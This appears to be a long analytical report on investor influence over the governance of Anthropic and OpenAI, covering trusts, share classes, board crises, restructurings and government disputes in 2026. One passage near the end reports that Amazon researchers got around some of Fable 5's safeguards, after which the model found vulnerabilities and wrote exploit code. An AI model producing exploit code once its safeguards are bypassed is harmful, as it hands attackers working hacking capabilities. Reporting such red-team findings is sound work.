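| May 2024 | Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the data company Confluent |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell | Former White House official and Microsoft finance chief |
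| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis |

Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment gave directors chosen by the trust a majority of the board. That majority lasted only a few weeks because Kreps resigned in May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. The charter at that time let the chief executive break most ties. Kreps's seat was still empty in early October, according to loops.

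The vacancy mattered only if the directors split according to who had appointed them, which boards rarely do. The trust lacked a majority because it had not filled a seat it had the right to fill, not because investors had taken the majority away. It left the seat open for at least four months while Anthropic was preparing the largest share sale in history.

### Who the trustees are

The trust has seats for five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit, and they elect new trustees by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. Anthropic says trustees hold none of its equity and do not share in its profits.

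Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that receives notice before a board appointment. Nasdaq requires most listed companies to have independent directors choose their board candidates, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. The notice gives the founders a chance to object but does not give them a veto.

Of the five original trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which works on medical care in poorer countries. By late October 2026 three newer trustees had joined him:

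- Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.
- Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating.

The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. The move is awkward because the trust's value lies in its independence. A trustee who hopes to work at Anthropic may be reluctant to oppose its executives, even if the trust's rules forbid trustees from holding a financial stake in the company.

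Trustees choose their own successors, so investors can't place anyone on the trust. People outside the trust also can't easily correct the trustees if they become careless or too close to management.

### Who can overrule the trust

From the beginning, Anthropic gave stockholders a way to override the trust. The company said in 2023 that a large enough majority of them could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It called the arrangement experimental and said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power.

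Anthropic did not say at the time how large a majority was needed to abolish the trustees' powers. Critics argued that trustees who know investors can do this will avoid doing anything investors strongly dislike. The strength of this criticism depends on the threshold. If it had been 80% and the founders and employees had held more than a fifth of the relevant votes, outside investors could not have reached it without their help. With a lower threshold, or if the founders' and employees' stakes had been diluted further, outside investors might have reached it alone.

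The trust's rules stayed private for three years. The September 2026 charter, which loops examined, gave stockholders no way to override the trust on their own. Converting Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes. From this, loops inferred that any override had to be in the trust agreement, and urged Anthropic to publish the agreement. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque because Anthropic had not disclosed its rules. Four days later, the company published the trust agreement with its prospectus.

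The listing largely settled the worry about investors, since public shareholders can't form a majority of the general vote without the founders. But it strengthened the criticism that the founders, rather than the trust, have the final say. Mowshowitz read the prospectus in detail and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Popular AI describes Class E as voting on specified protections. If the founders need the employees' support to overrule the trust, Class E is a check on the founders as well as a threat to the trustees. In that case, four founders could not remove the trust's powers without persuading a workforce that includes the people who test the models.

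It is hard to predict how those employees would vote. Many joined because of the company's mission, and they know more about its models than any trustee. But they also own stock and options worth hundreds of billions of dollars and work for the founders. In a dispute with the trust, the founders could make their case to the staff every day. OpenAI's employees overwhelmingly supported their chief executive in 2023 after the nonprofit's board dismissed him.

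The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. The founders' 50.1% gives them no vote on those four seats. In an ordinary disagreement, such as whether to delay a model, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three. The founders' advantage would appear in a lasting conflict, when they could ask the employees to help them change the rules. Knowing this, the trustees might pick directors whom the founders find acceptable.

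Anthropic also planned for the end of the trust's power, saying in the prospectus that it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if somebody with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But those provisions give directors wide discretion, so who elects them would still matter most.

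### Do the trustees know enough about AI?

Anthropic says in its prospectus that the trustees have expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The first trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on making AI systems do what people intend, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND. Both had left by the end of April 2024. None of the four trustees in office when the company listed had made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

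The trustees' main job is to choose directors, and they have no authority over strategy or daily management. Running a large institution may prepare someone well to judge who should oversee one. Stubbs, a trustee, advises the US government on defence and technology, and so is used to weighing technical evidence.

This answer would be stronger if the trust had put AI safety specialists on the board. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell. Daniela Amodei praised Narasimhan for bringing more than 35 new medicines through development and approval in one of the world's most regulated industries. That experience is relevant because a drug company must also decide when the evidence of safety is good enough to release a product. But regulators set the tests for new drugs, whereas AI developers design many of their own, so somebody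 on the committee has to recognise when a test is too easy.

Trustees also depend on the company for information. They receive advance notice of certain important actions, which, according to loops, include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the sale of a majority of the shares. This lets the trustees raise concerns with their directors before the company acts, but they learn little from it about ordinary safety decisions, such as whether a worrying test result deserves another month of work. For those, they have to rely on executives, directors and staff.

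The public can see a little of the trust's work in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which ends with a commentary by the trustees. Anthropic plans to publish such a report every year, more often than the law requires. The report assesses progress toward five goals, the first of which is solving the technical problems of AI safety. Anthropic chose the goals and wrote the assessment, so the trustees' commentary is the part closest to an outside view.

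### The investors' complaint

Investors can complain that they supply the money but have no say in how the company uses it. Anthropic acknowledges this in a prospectus passage quoted by Lichtenberg, warning buyers of Class A shares that their votes will generally not change the result of any shareholder decision or board election. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes another passage, where Anthropic warns that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests even in the long term.

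The law professor Jesse Fried made a similar complaint to Fortune about the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. In response, several American states sold their pension funds' investments in Unilever, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion of market value in the following months. Fried objected that the board's members could damage the parent company as much as they liked and "couldn't easily be removed".

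The size of Unilever's loss is weak evidence for Fried's argument, because rising costs were also hurting the company's shares that year. But the objection to guardians who answer to nobody does not depend on how much Unilever lost. Anthropic's trustees have more power than Ben & Jerry's board did, since they choose most of the directors of the whole company, and they have no money at risk if those directors make an expensive mistake.

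Unlike people whose rights disappear after they invest, public investors could read the terms before buying, and they still bought $93.5 billion of the shares. Founder control is also common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed them by 2.4 points.

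Those returns do not prove that removing shareholders' power makes a company more valuable. Founders with a very promising business can demand special votes, while those who struggle to find buyers for their shares cannot, so companies with several share classes may have been stronger to begin with. Most founders with special votes also profit when the shares rise. Anthropic's founders do too, but its trustees don't, and investors have much less experience with a board whose majority answers to people with no financial interest in the company.

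### What Google promised DeepMind

DeepMind's founders tried to protect their mission through an agreement with a single owner. Google bought the London laboratory in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, had asked for an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology and for a ban on military uses. Google agreed to both but never disclosed who sat on the board or what it decided.

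Google owned all of DeepMind's shares, so it could choose the directors and set the budget. An ethics board could advise, but it could not elect directors because it had no stock like Anthropic's Class T. The founders could have complained that Google was neglecting its promises, but they now worked for Google.

DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had sought a legal structure similar to a nonprofit's because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. A review body made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work instead.

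DeepMind's financial dependence on Google had weakened its position. It lost about £477 million in 2019, and the same year its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. If DeepMind had left Google, it would have needed another source of funding on that scale, as well as the computing power that Google provided. Google had little reason to keep paying for research it no longer controlled.

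Anthropic created its trust when no single investor owned the company and before it had raised most of its money. Later investors had to accept the trust if they wanted shares. DeepMind's founders, by contrast, were asking Google, which already owned the company, to give back control it had paid for.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of both. In 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

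## How did investors shape the governance of OpenAI?

OpenAI started with tighter limits on its investors than Anthropic has ever had. A nonprofit controlled the company, and contracts capped investors' profits. By the end of 2025 the caps were gone. The nonprofit kept the right to choose the company's directors, but its board gave way within five days the one time it openly defied investors and staff, in November 2023.

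### The capped-profit company

In 2019 OpenAI was a laboratory of about 100 people that wanted far more computing power than donors could pay for. It expected to need billions of dollars and knew of no legal structure that would let it raise the money and still put its mission first (OpenAI, 2019). It therefore set up OpenAI LP, a partnership in which investors and employees could hold stakes while the nonprofit's board stayed in charge.

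Investors signed papers accepting that the partnership's duty to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles, came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. The papers included advice to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own stakes in the partnership. Those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payments to investors.

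OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which could return at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion. The nonprofit would get nothing from the stake if it earned $1 billion or less, so the cap mattered only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale, as its founders hoped it would. OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each investor and expected later ones to accept lower multiples.

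In a July 2019 email, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, noted that the profit cap was larger than the value of 90% of public companies and wrote that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to profit mainly from selling cloud computing to OpenAI.

### What Microsoft received

Hood's email became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, alleged that they had betrayed the nonprofit's mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case. Musk's lawyers chose many of them to support his claims, so the selection may make Microsoft look more powerful than the full record would.

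Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in March 2021, and committed another $10 billion in January 2023. The first investment gave Microsoft a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and exclusive rights to supply its cloud computing.

Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI also gave it a veto over major decisions. Under the 2019 partnership agreement, investors who had contributed a majority of the capital had to approve "Major Decisions", including mergers, dissolution and changes to the company's structure. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the capital, so its approval was both necessary and sufficient. According to GeekWire, Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on investments, testified that the share reached 98% at one point and that Microsoft had never refused a request. The veto could still have influenced OpenAI's plans,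 because OpenAI had little reason to propose anything it expected Microsoft to reject. The UK's competition authority dated Microsoft's material influence over OpenAI from this first investment.

Microsoft later also hoped to profit from the investment itself. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that planning documents from early 2023 included a target return of $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion invested.

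The prospect of further investment also gave Microsoft influence over OpenAI. In 2019 OpenAI planned to develop technology rather than commercial products, and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe, human-level general AI. By 2022 the goal people at OpenAI mentioned most was $100 million in revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a vice president. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, needed to see that figure to justify the next investment. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales team. In January 2023 Altman asked Nadella when he wanted the paid version of ChatGPT to launch, and Nadella replied that sooner was best.

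None of this broke the 2019 rules. The nonprofit's directors could have told Altman to ignore the target, but OpenAI might then have lost $10 billion.

### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit's board had six members on 17 November 2023, and four of them voted to dismiss Altman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. The other two members were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

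Sutskever had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Toner and McCauley also testified that nobody had told them about ChatGPT's release in 2022 beforehand, and that they learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. In public, the directors said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

| Day | Events |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | The board dismisses Altman, removes Brockman as a director and makes Murati interim chief executive. Brockman and several senior researchers resign. |
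| Saturday 18 November | Microsoft's lawyers prepare a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. |
| Sunday 19 November | The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Late that night, Nadella announces that Microsoft will hire Altman and Brockman. |
| Monday 20 November | More than 700 of about 770 employees threaten to follow them unless the directors resign. Sutskever signs the letter too. |
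| Tuesday 21 November | Altman and the directors agree on his return and a new board. |

Microsoft had no seat on the board and no advance say in Altman's dismissal. Murati called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. By the next evening, Microsoft had the papers ready to create the subsidiary. It estimated that hiring the whole team would cost about $25 billion, including the cost of matching the OpenAI stock that employees stood to lose. Nadella testified that he would have preferred to avoid this, but that the worst outcome was for OpenAI's staff to leave for Microsoft's competitors. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, Nadella (2023) said on the Sunday that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI, while the company was preparing to hire OpenAI's leaders.

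Other investors had less to offer, but several pressed for Altman's return. The venture firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the deal in doubt. Reuters reported that some investors were considering suing the board, but they would have had a weak case because they had signed agreements that put OpenAI's mission ahead of their profits.

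The directors could legally have refused, kept Shear as chief executive and accepted the resignations, but they would then have controlled a company with almost no staff. In most companies, staff who threaten to resign together have to find new jobs one by one and give up any shares they have not yet earned. Microsoft's offer spared OpenAI's staff both. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing and held a licence to its technology, so the team could have continued much of its work there. According to California Insider, Toner testified that Microsoft had been a critical, if indirect, participant in the outcome.

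The directors also disagreed about whether losing the company would be acceptable. According to the employees' letter, the board had told OpenAI's managers that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that he had not wanted the company to be destroyed. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* quotes his testimony on why a laboratory needs investors: "If there's no funding, there is no big computer." The testimony also revealed that he had a stake in OpenAI, which Republic World reports was worth about $7 billion by May 2026.

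Sutskever also confirmed that the remaining directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic during the crisis. Under the 2019 plan, OpenAI was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing. But mergers counted as Major Decisions, so Microsoft could probably have blocked one.

More explanation from the board might have made a difference. Nadella testified that nobody gave him a specific reason for the dismissal, and he called the directors' handling of it "amateur city". The four directors also would not give employees detailed reasons, though they were asking hundreds of them to give up a great deal of money and a leader most of them trusted.

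### Choosing the new board

On the Tuesday, Altman discussed possible directors by text message with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Scott gave "a strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, according to GeekWire. Nadella objected to Bing Gordon, an investor and former Amazon director. He acknowledged in court that he had opposed both candidates because of their ties to competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board a few months later.

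Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Smith thought Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was too unpredictable, but Summers joined the first new board with D'Angelo and the software executive Bret Taylor. Toner and McCauley left. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat and had to accept an internal investigation (Meyer, 2023, *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*). He rejoined the board in March 2024 after the investigators concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

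Nadella testified that Altman had started the conversation about board candidates and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. The board was legally free to do so, but Altman was seeking approval from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, while he negotiated with the directors. Microsoft could therefore rule out a candidate before the directors considered them. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why he had not suggested anyone with a background in safety, he answered that he had not thought safety was the problem.

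*OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals* (Meyer, 2023) reports that the enlarged board would have no seats for Microsoft or other investors. Microsoft accepted an observer position instead.

### Money that depended on a new structure

After the crisis, investors began to put demands about OpenAI's structure into their contracts. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, in a round led by Thrive. According to press reports, the investors could turn their money into debt if OpenAI did not become a more ordinary for-profit company within two years. OpenAI would then have owed them the $6.6 billion with interest, whether or not it was profitable.

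In March 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, which would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, investors in the two rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion.

Under these terms, the nonprofit's directors still had the legal right to reject a new structure, but if they did, OpenAI would lose $20 billion it was counting on and might have to repay billions more. But OpenAI had agreed to the terms, and Altman and his colleagues also wanted a simpler structure, so the deadlines partly served to hold the company to its own plan.

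That plan, which OpenAI announced in December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it was based, opposed this. Both supervise charities and can go to court to protect charitable assets. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, but that everyone would hold ordinary stock with no cap on returns. Altman said the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but no longer did with many strong competitors.

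Microsoft still had to approve the change. Fortune (2025) describes the negotiations, which lasted nearly a year, as OpenAI's main obstacle. Microsoft's bankers at Morgan Stanley valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while OpenAI's bankers at Goldman Sachs valued it at $353 billion. The companies settled on a 32.5% stake for Microsoft, before dilution from recent funding rounds.

SoftBank approved its last $22.5 billion for OpenAI on the condition that the company complete its restructuring, which it did a few days later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). SoftBank paid even though the nonprofit kept control. It, at least, seems to have cared more about getting ordinary shares with unlimited returns than about having a say over who ran the company.

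### The October 2025 settlement

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the ownership on that day, when the company's valuation was $500 billion:

| Holder | Stake | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about 27% | about $135 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | about $130 billion |
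| Employees, former employees and other investors | 47% | about $235 billion |

The foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

The foundation holds special shares, called Class N, that let it appoint all of OpenAI's directors and replace them at any time. Anthropic uses the same name for shares with almost no votes. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI also needs the foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell the company or, with narrow exceptions, issue other shares that vote in board elections. The foundation therefore has a stronger position on paper than Anthropic's trust, which elects four of seven directors.

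The two attorneys general agreed not to object in return for a set of promises, several of which concern safety:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must leave stockholders' financial interests aside.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
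- The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- The foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker rights for its special shares.

The first promise goes well beyond public benefit corporation law, which lets directors weigh safety against profit. OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the sales lost by delaying a dangerous model. They would still have to decide whether a problem counted as a safety issue, and a director worried about sales might find reasons to say it did not.

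Outsiders can also do more to enforce these promises than at an ordinary public benefit corporation, where only stockholders can enforce the balance. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. But an attorney general is an elected politician with many other duties, and may not want to fight one of the country's most valuable companies over a technical judgement.

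The foundation's greatest weakness is that it isn't very separate from the company. Seven of its eight directors, including Altman, also joined the company's board, and only Kolter did not. If the foundation's board voted on whether to remove the company's directors, most of its members would be voting on their own seats. OpenAI promised that a second foundation director would be off the company's board within a year. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to the mission, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

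The foundation's wealth also depends almost entirely on the company's value, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake. Stopping a profitable model would leave the foundation with less money for its charitable work. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) presents the same link as an advantage, since the foundation will have more to give away if the company does well.

### Microsoft's rights after the restructuring

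Before October 2025, OpenAI's board had the unusual power to cut off Microsoft, the company's largest investor, from later models by declaring that OpenAI had created artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Nobody knew when the board might declare AGI, so this power made Microsoft's investment less certain and gave the board leverage.

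The new agreement weakened this power. An independent panel would have to confirm any declaration (OpenAI, 2025), and Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if the panel did so. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which in exchange gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts. Six days later, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

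OpenAI and Microsoft changed their terms again in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. Willison (2026) concluded from the wording about technical progress that the AGI clause no longer applied. The revenue-sharing payments are reportedly capped at $38 billion (Business Today, *OpenAI-Microsoft cap AI revenue-sharing payouts at $38 billion*, 2026).

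OpenAI became much less dependent on Microsoft, but the nonprofit's board lost its power to cut Microsoft off. The company gained more freedom from this trade than the nonprofit did.

### New owners and a postponed listing

Once OpenAI could issue ordinary shares, it raised far more money. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion in investment that February: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. Other investors brought the round to about $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. According to 凤凰网's *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%* (2026), Nvidia and SoftBank had paid their last instalments by the start of October. By then, SoftBank had invested about $64.6 billion for roughly 13% of the company.

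The round diluted shareholders who did not take part by about 14%. If the foundation and Microsoft neither bought nor sold shares, the foundation's stake fell to about 22% and Microsoft's to about 23%, before counting any new stock for employees. A smaller stake does not reduce the foundation's power to appoint directors.

Amazon has now invested more in OpenAI than in Anthropic, although its $50 billion bought only about 6% of OpenAI. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) sees such stakes as hedges in case the big companies' own AI falls behind. He thinks these companies avoid controlling stakes only because those would attract regulators. An investor with stakes in several competitors has less need to control any of them, but may learn a good deal about each.

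In June 2026, OpenAI took a first step toward selling shares to the public by filing confidential paperwork with the US securities regulator, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Altman later ruled out a listing in 2026, and by September OpenAI was discussing another private round, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) says the round raised $11 billion in early November. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the foundation's 22% stake would be worth about $275 billion.

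If OpenAI goes public, its public shareholders will have no vote on directors unless the foundation agrees to give them one. Future investors could still ask the foundation to give up its special shares as a condition of investing, just as earlier investors set conditions about the company's structure, but the foundation's board would decide whether to agree.

### Did investors dilute the mission or pay for it?

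Critics think investors gradually got what the original design was meant to deny them. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because it has never imposed its values on the business. The 2023 board did try, and its failure arguably supports his point more than inaction would have. According to Daily Journal, Musk argued in court that Microsoft's 2023 investment had effectively removed the profit caps. He has an interest in the dispute because his company SpaceX sells a competing model.

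According to Fortune (2026), the jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. The trial therefore ended without a decision on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

OpenAI responds that its old structure could not fund its work. Taylor maintains that the foundation still controls the business and now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. He also announced an initial commitment of $25 billion for medical research and protection against the risks of AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the foundation's 2025 grants at only about $41 million, though it had held most of its new wealth for just two months, and in shares rather than cash.

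Whether the nonprofit made a good bargain depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. The table compares what the nonprofit would have received under the old caps with what it would receive from a 26% stake, ignoring dilution and the warrant. It assumes the caps would have let investors and employees take the first $1 trillion, with everything above that going to the nonprofit. OpenAI has never published the real total.

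| Total value to share out | Nonprofit under the caps | Nonprofit with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $800 billion | nothing | $208 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

In this example, the nonprofit does better with ordinary shares unless OpenAI becomes worth more than about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit gave up most of the value in that extreme case, which the founders had designed the caps for. In 2019, the founders expected a successful OpenAI to create far more value than it would owe its investors and staff.

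Under its old capped-profit structure, OpenAI raised $13 billion from Microsoft and another $6.6 billion in 2024, though the later investors insisted on a way to withdraw their money. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank seem less likely to have invested $110 billion for capped returns while Anthropic offered uncapped ones. Anthropic's success also suggests that investors minded the caps more than the nonprofit's control, since they paid Anthropic tens of billions of dollars for shares that could not elect most of its board. OpenAI probably had to give up the caps to keep pace with its competitors, but it did not have to weaken the nonprofit's control, and its first plan to do so failed because two attorneys general objected.

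## Have investors swayed safety decisions at Anthropic?

Investors intervened in at least two safety disputes between Anthropic and the US government in 2026. In one, some investors tried to calm a dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In the other, Amazon's chief executive told officials about a weakness in a new Anthropic model, and a day later the government forced the model off the market. Also in 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, but no public evidence links investors to that decision.

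### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic was supplying Claude to the US military under a contract worth up to $200 million when the Pentagon sought new terms letting it use the models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted written exceptions barring the military from using Claude to control autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. When they failed to agree in February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". No US business had received that label before, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The label bars the armed forces from using Claude, and defence contractors from using it in their Pentagon work.

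The contract was small for Anthropic's investors, but the label was a serious threat. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all sell to the military, so this would have cut Anthropic off from its cloud and chip suppliers. The formal order was narrower, but Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, still told a court in March that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

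Reuters reported in early March that Amodei had discussed the dispute with large investors and partners, including Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Some investors were also contacting people they knew in the Trump administration to ease the tension. They wanted a settlement that would avoid a wider ban, and some thought Amodei had needlessly antagonised officials. An investor could criticise his diplomacy in this way and still support both exceptions. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, so outsiders can't tell how hard anyone pushed.

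Anthropic kept both exceptions and sued the government. But Amodei apologised in March for the tone of a leaked message to staff about the dispute, so investors may have had some effect on how the company argued. Microsoft, another investor, supported Anthropic in court.

The government had used two laws against Anthropic, and the cases reached different courts. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

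Refusing the Pentagon hurt Anthropic less than its investors had feared. In May, three months after the label, new investors who all knew about the dispute valued the company at $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February. Anthropic's sales to businesses were growing very fast at the time, and the same investors might have been much less patient with a company whose sales were weaker.

### Amazon's call to the White House

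On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so the company gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, went on general sale.

Amazon researchers soon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

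Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the problem. On 11 June, Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about an unrelated subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day, adding that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other developers' models.

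This version comes from people familiar with Amazon. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had tested Fable on its own initiative, because a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon has said publicly only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required Anthropic to get the government's approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreign national as an export even when it happens inside the country, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

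Anthropic and the administration disagreed about almost everything that led to the order. The table draws on Herrera and Nolan and on Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), both of which relied largely on unnamed sources.

| | Anthropic's side | The administration's side |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | The company told the government about its plans several times and heard no objection. | Anthropic did not treat the release seriously enough. |
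| Before the order | A call at 1 p.m. on Friday set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat. | Officials had spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. |
| The weakness | It was relatively simple, and other models could do the same things. | It gave users access to dangerous hacking abilities. |
| The remedy | A narrow weakness should not force a company to recall a model. | The government would not have acted if Anthropic had fixed the weakness or paused access. |

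The public evidence on how serious the weakness was favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from the company. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested, including some much smaller ones, could produce the same demonstration. It gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and who told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the findings. Officials did have security researchers check Amazon's work before Trump approved the order, according to the technology news site iClarified (2026). But Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence.

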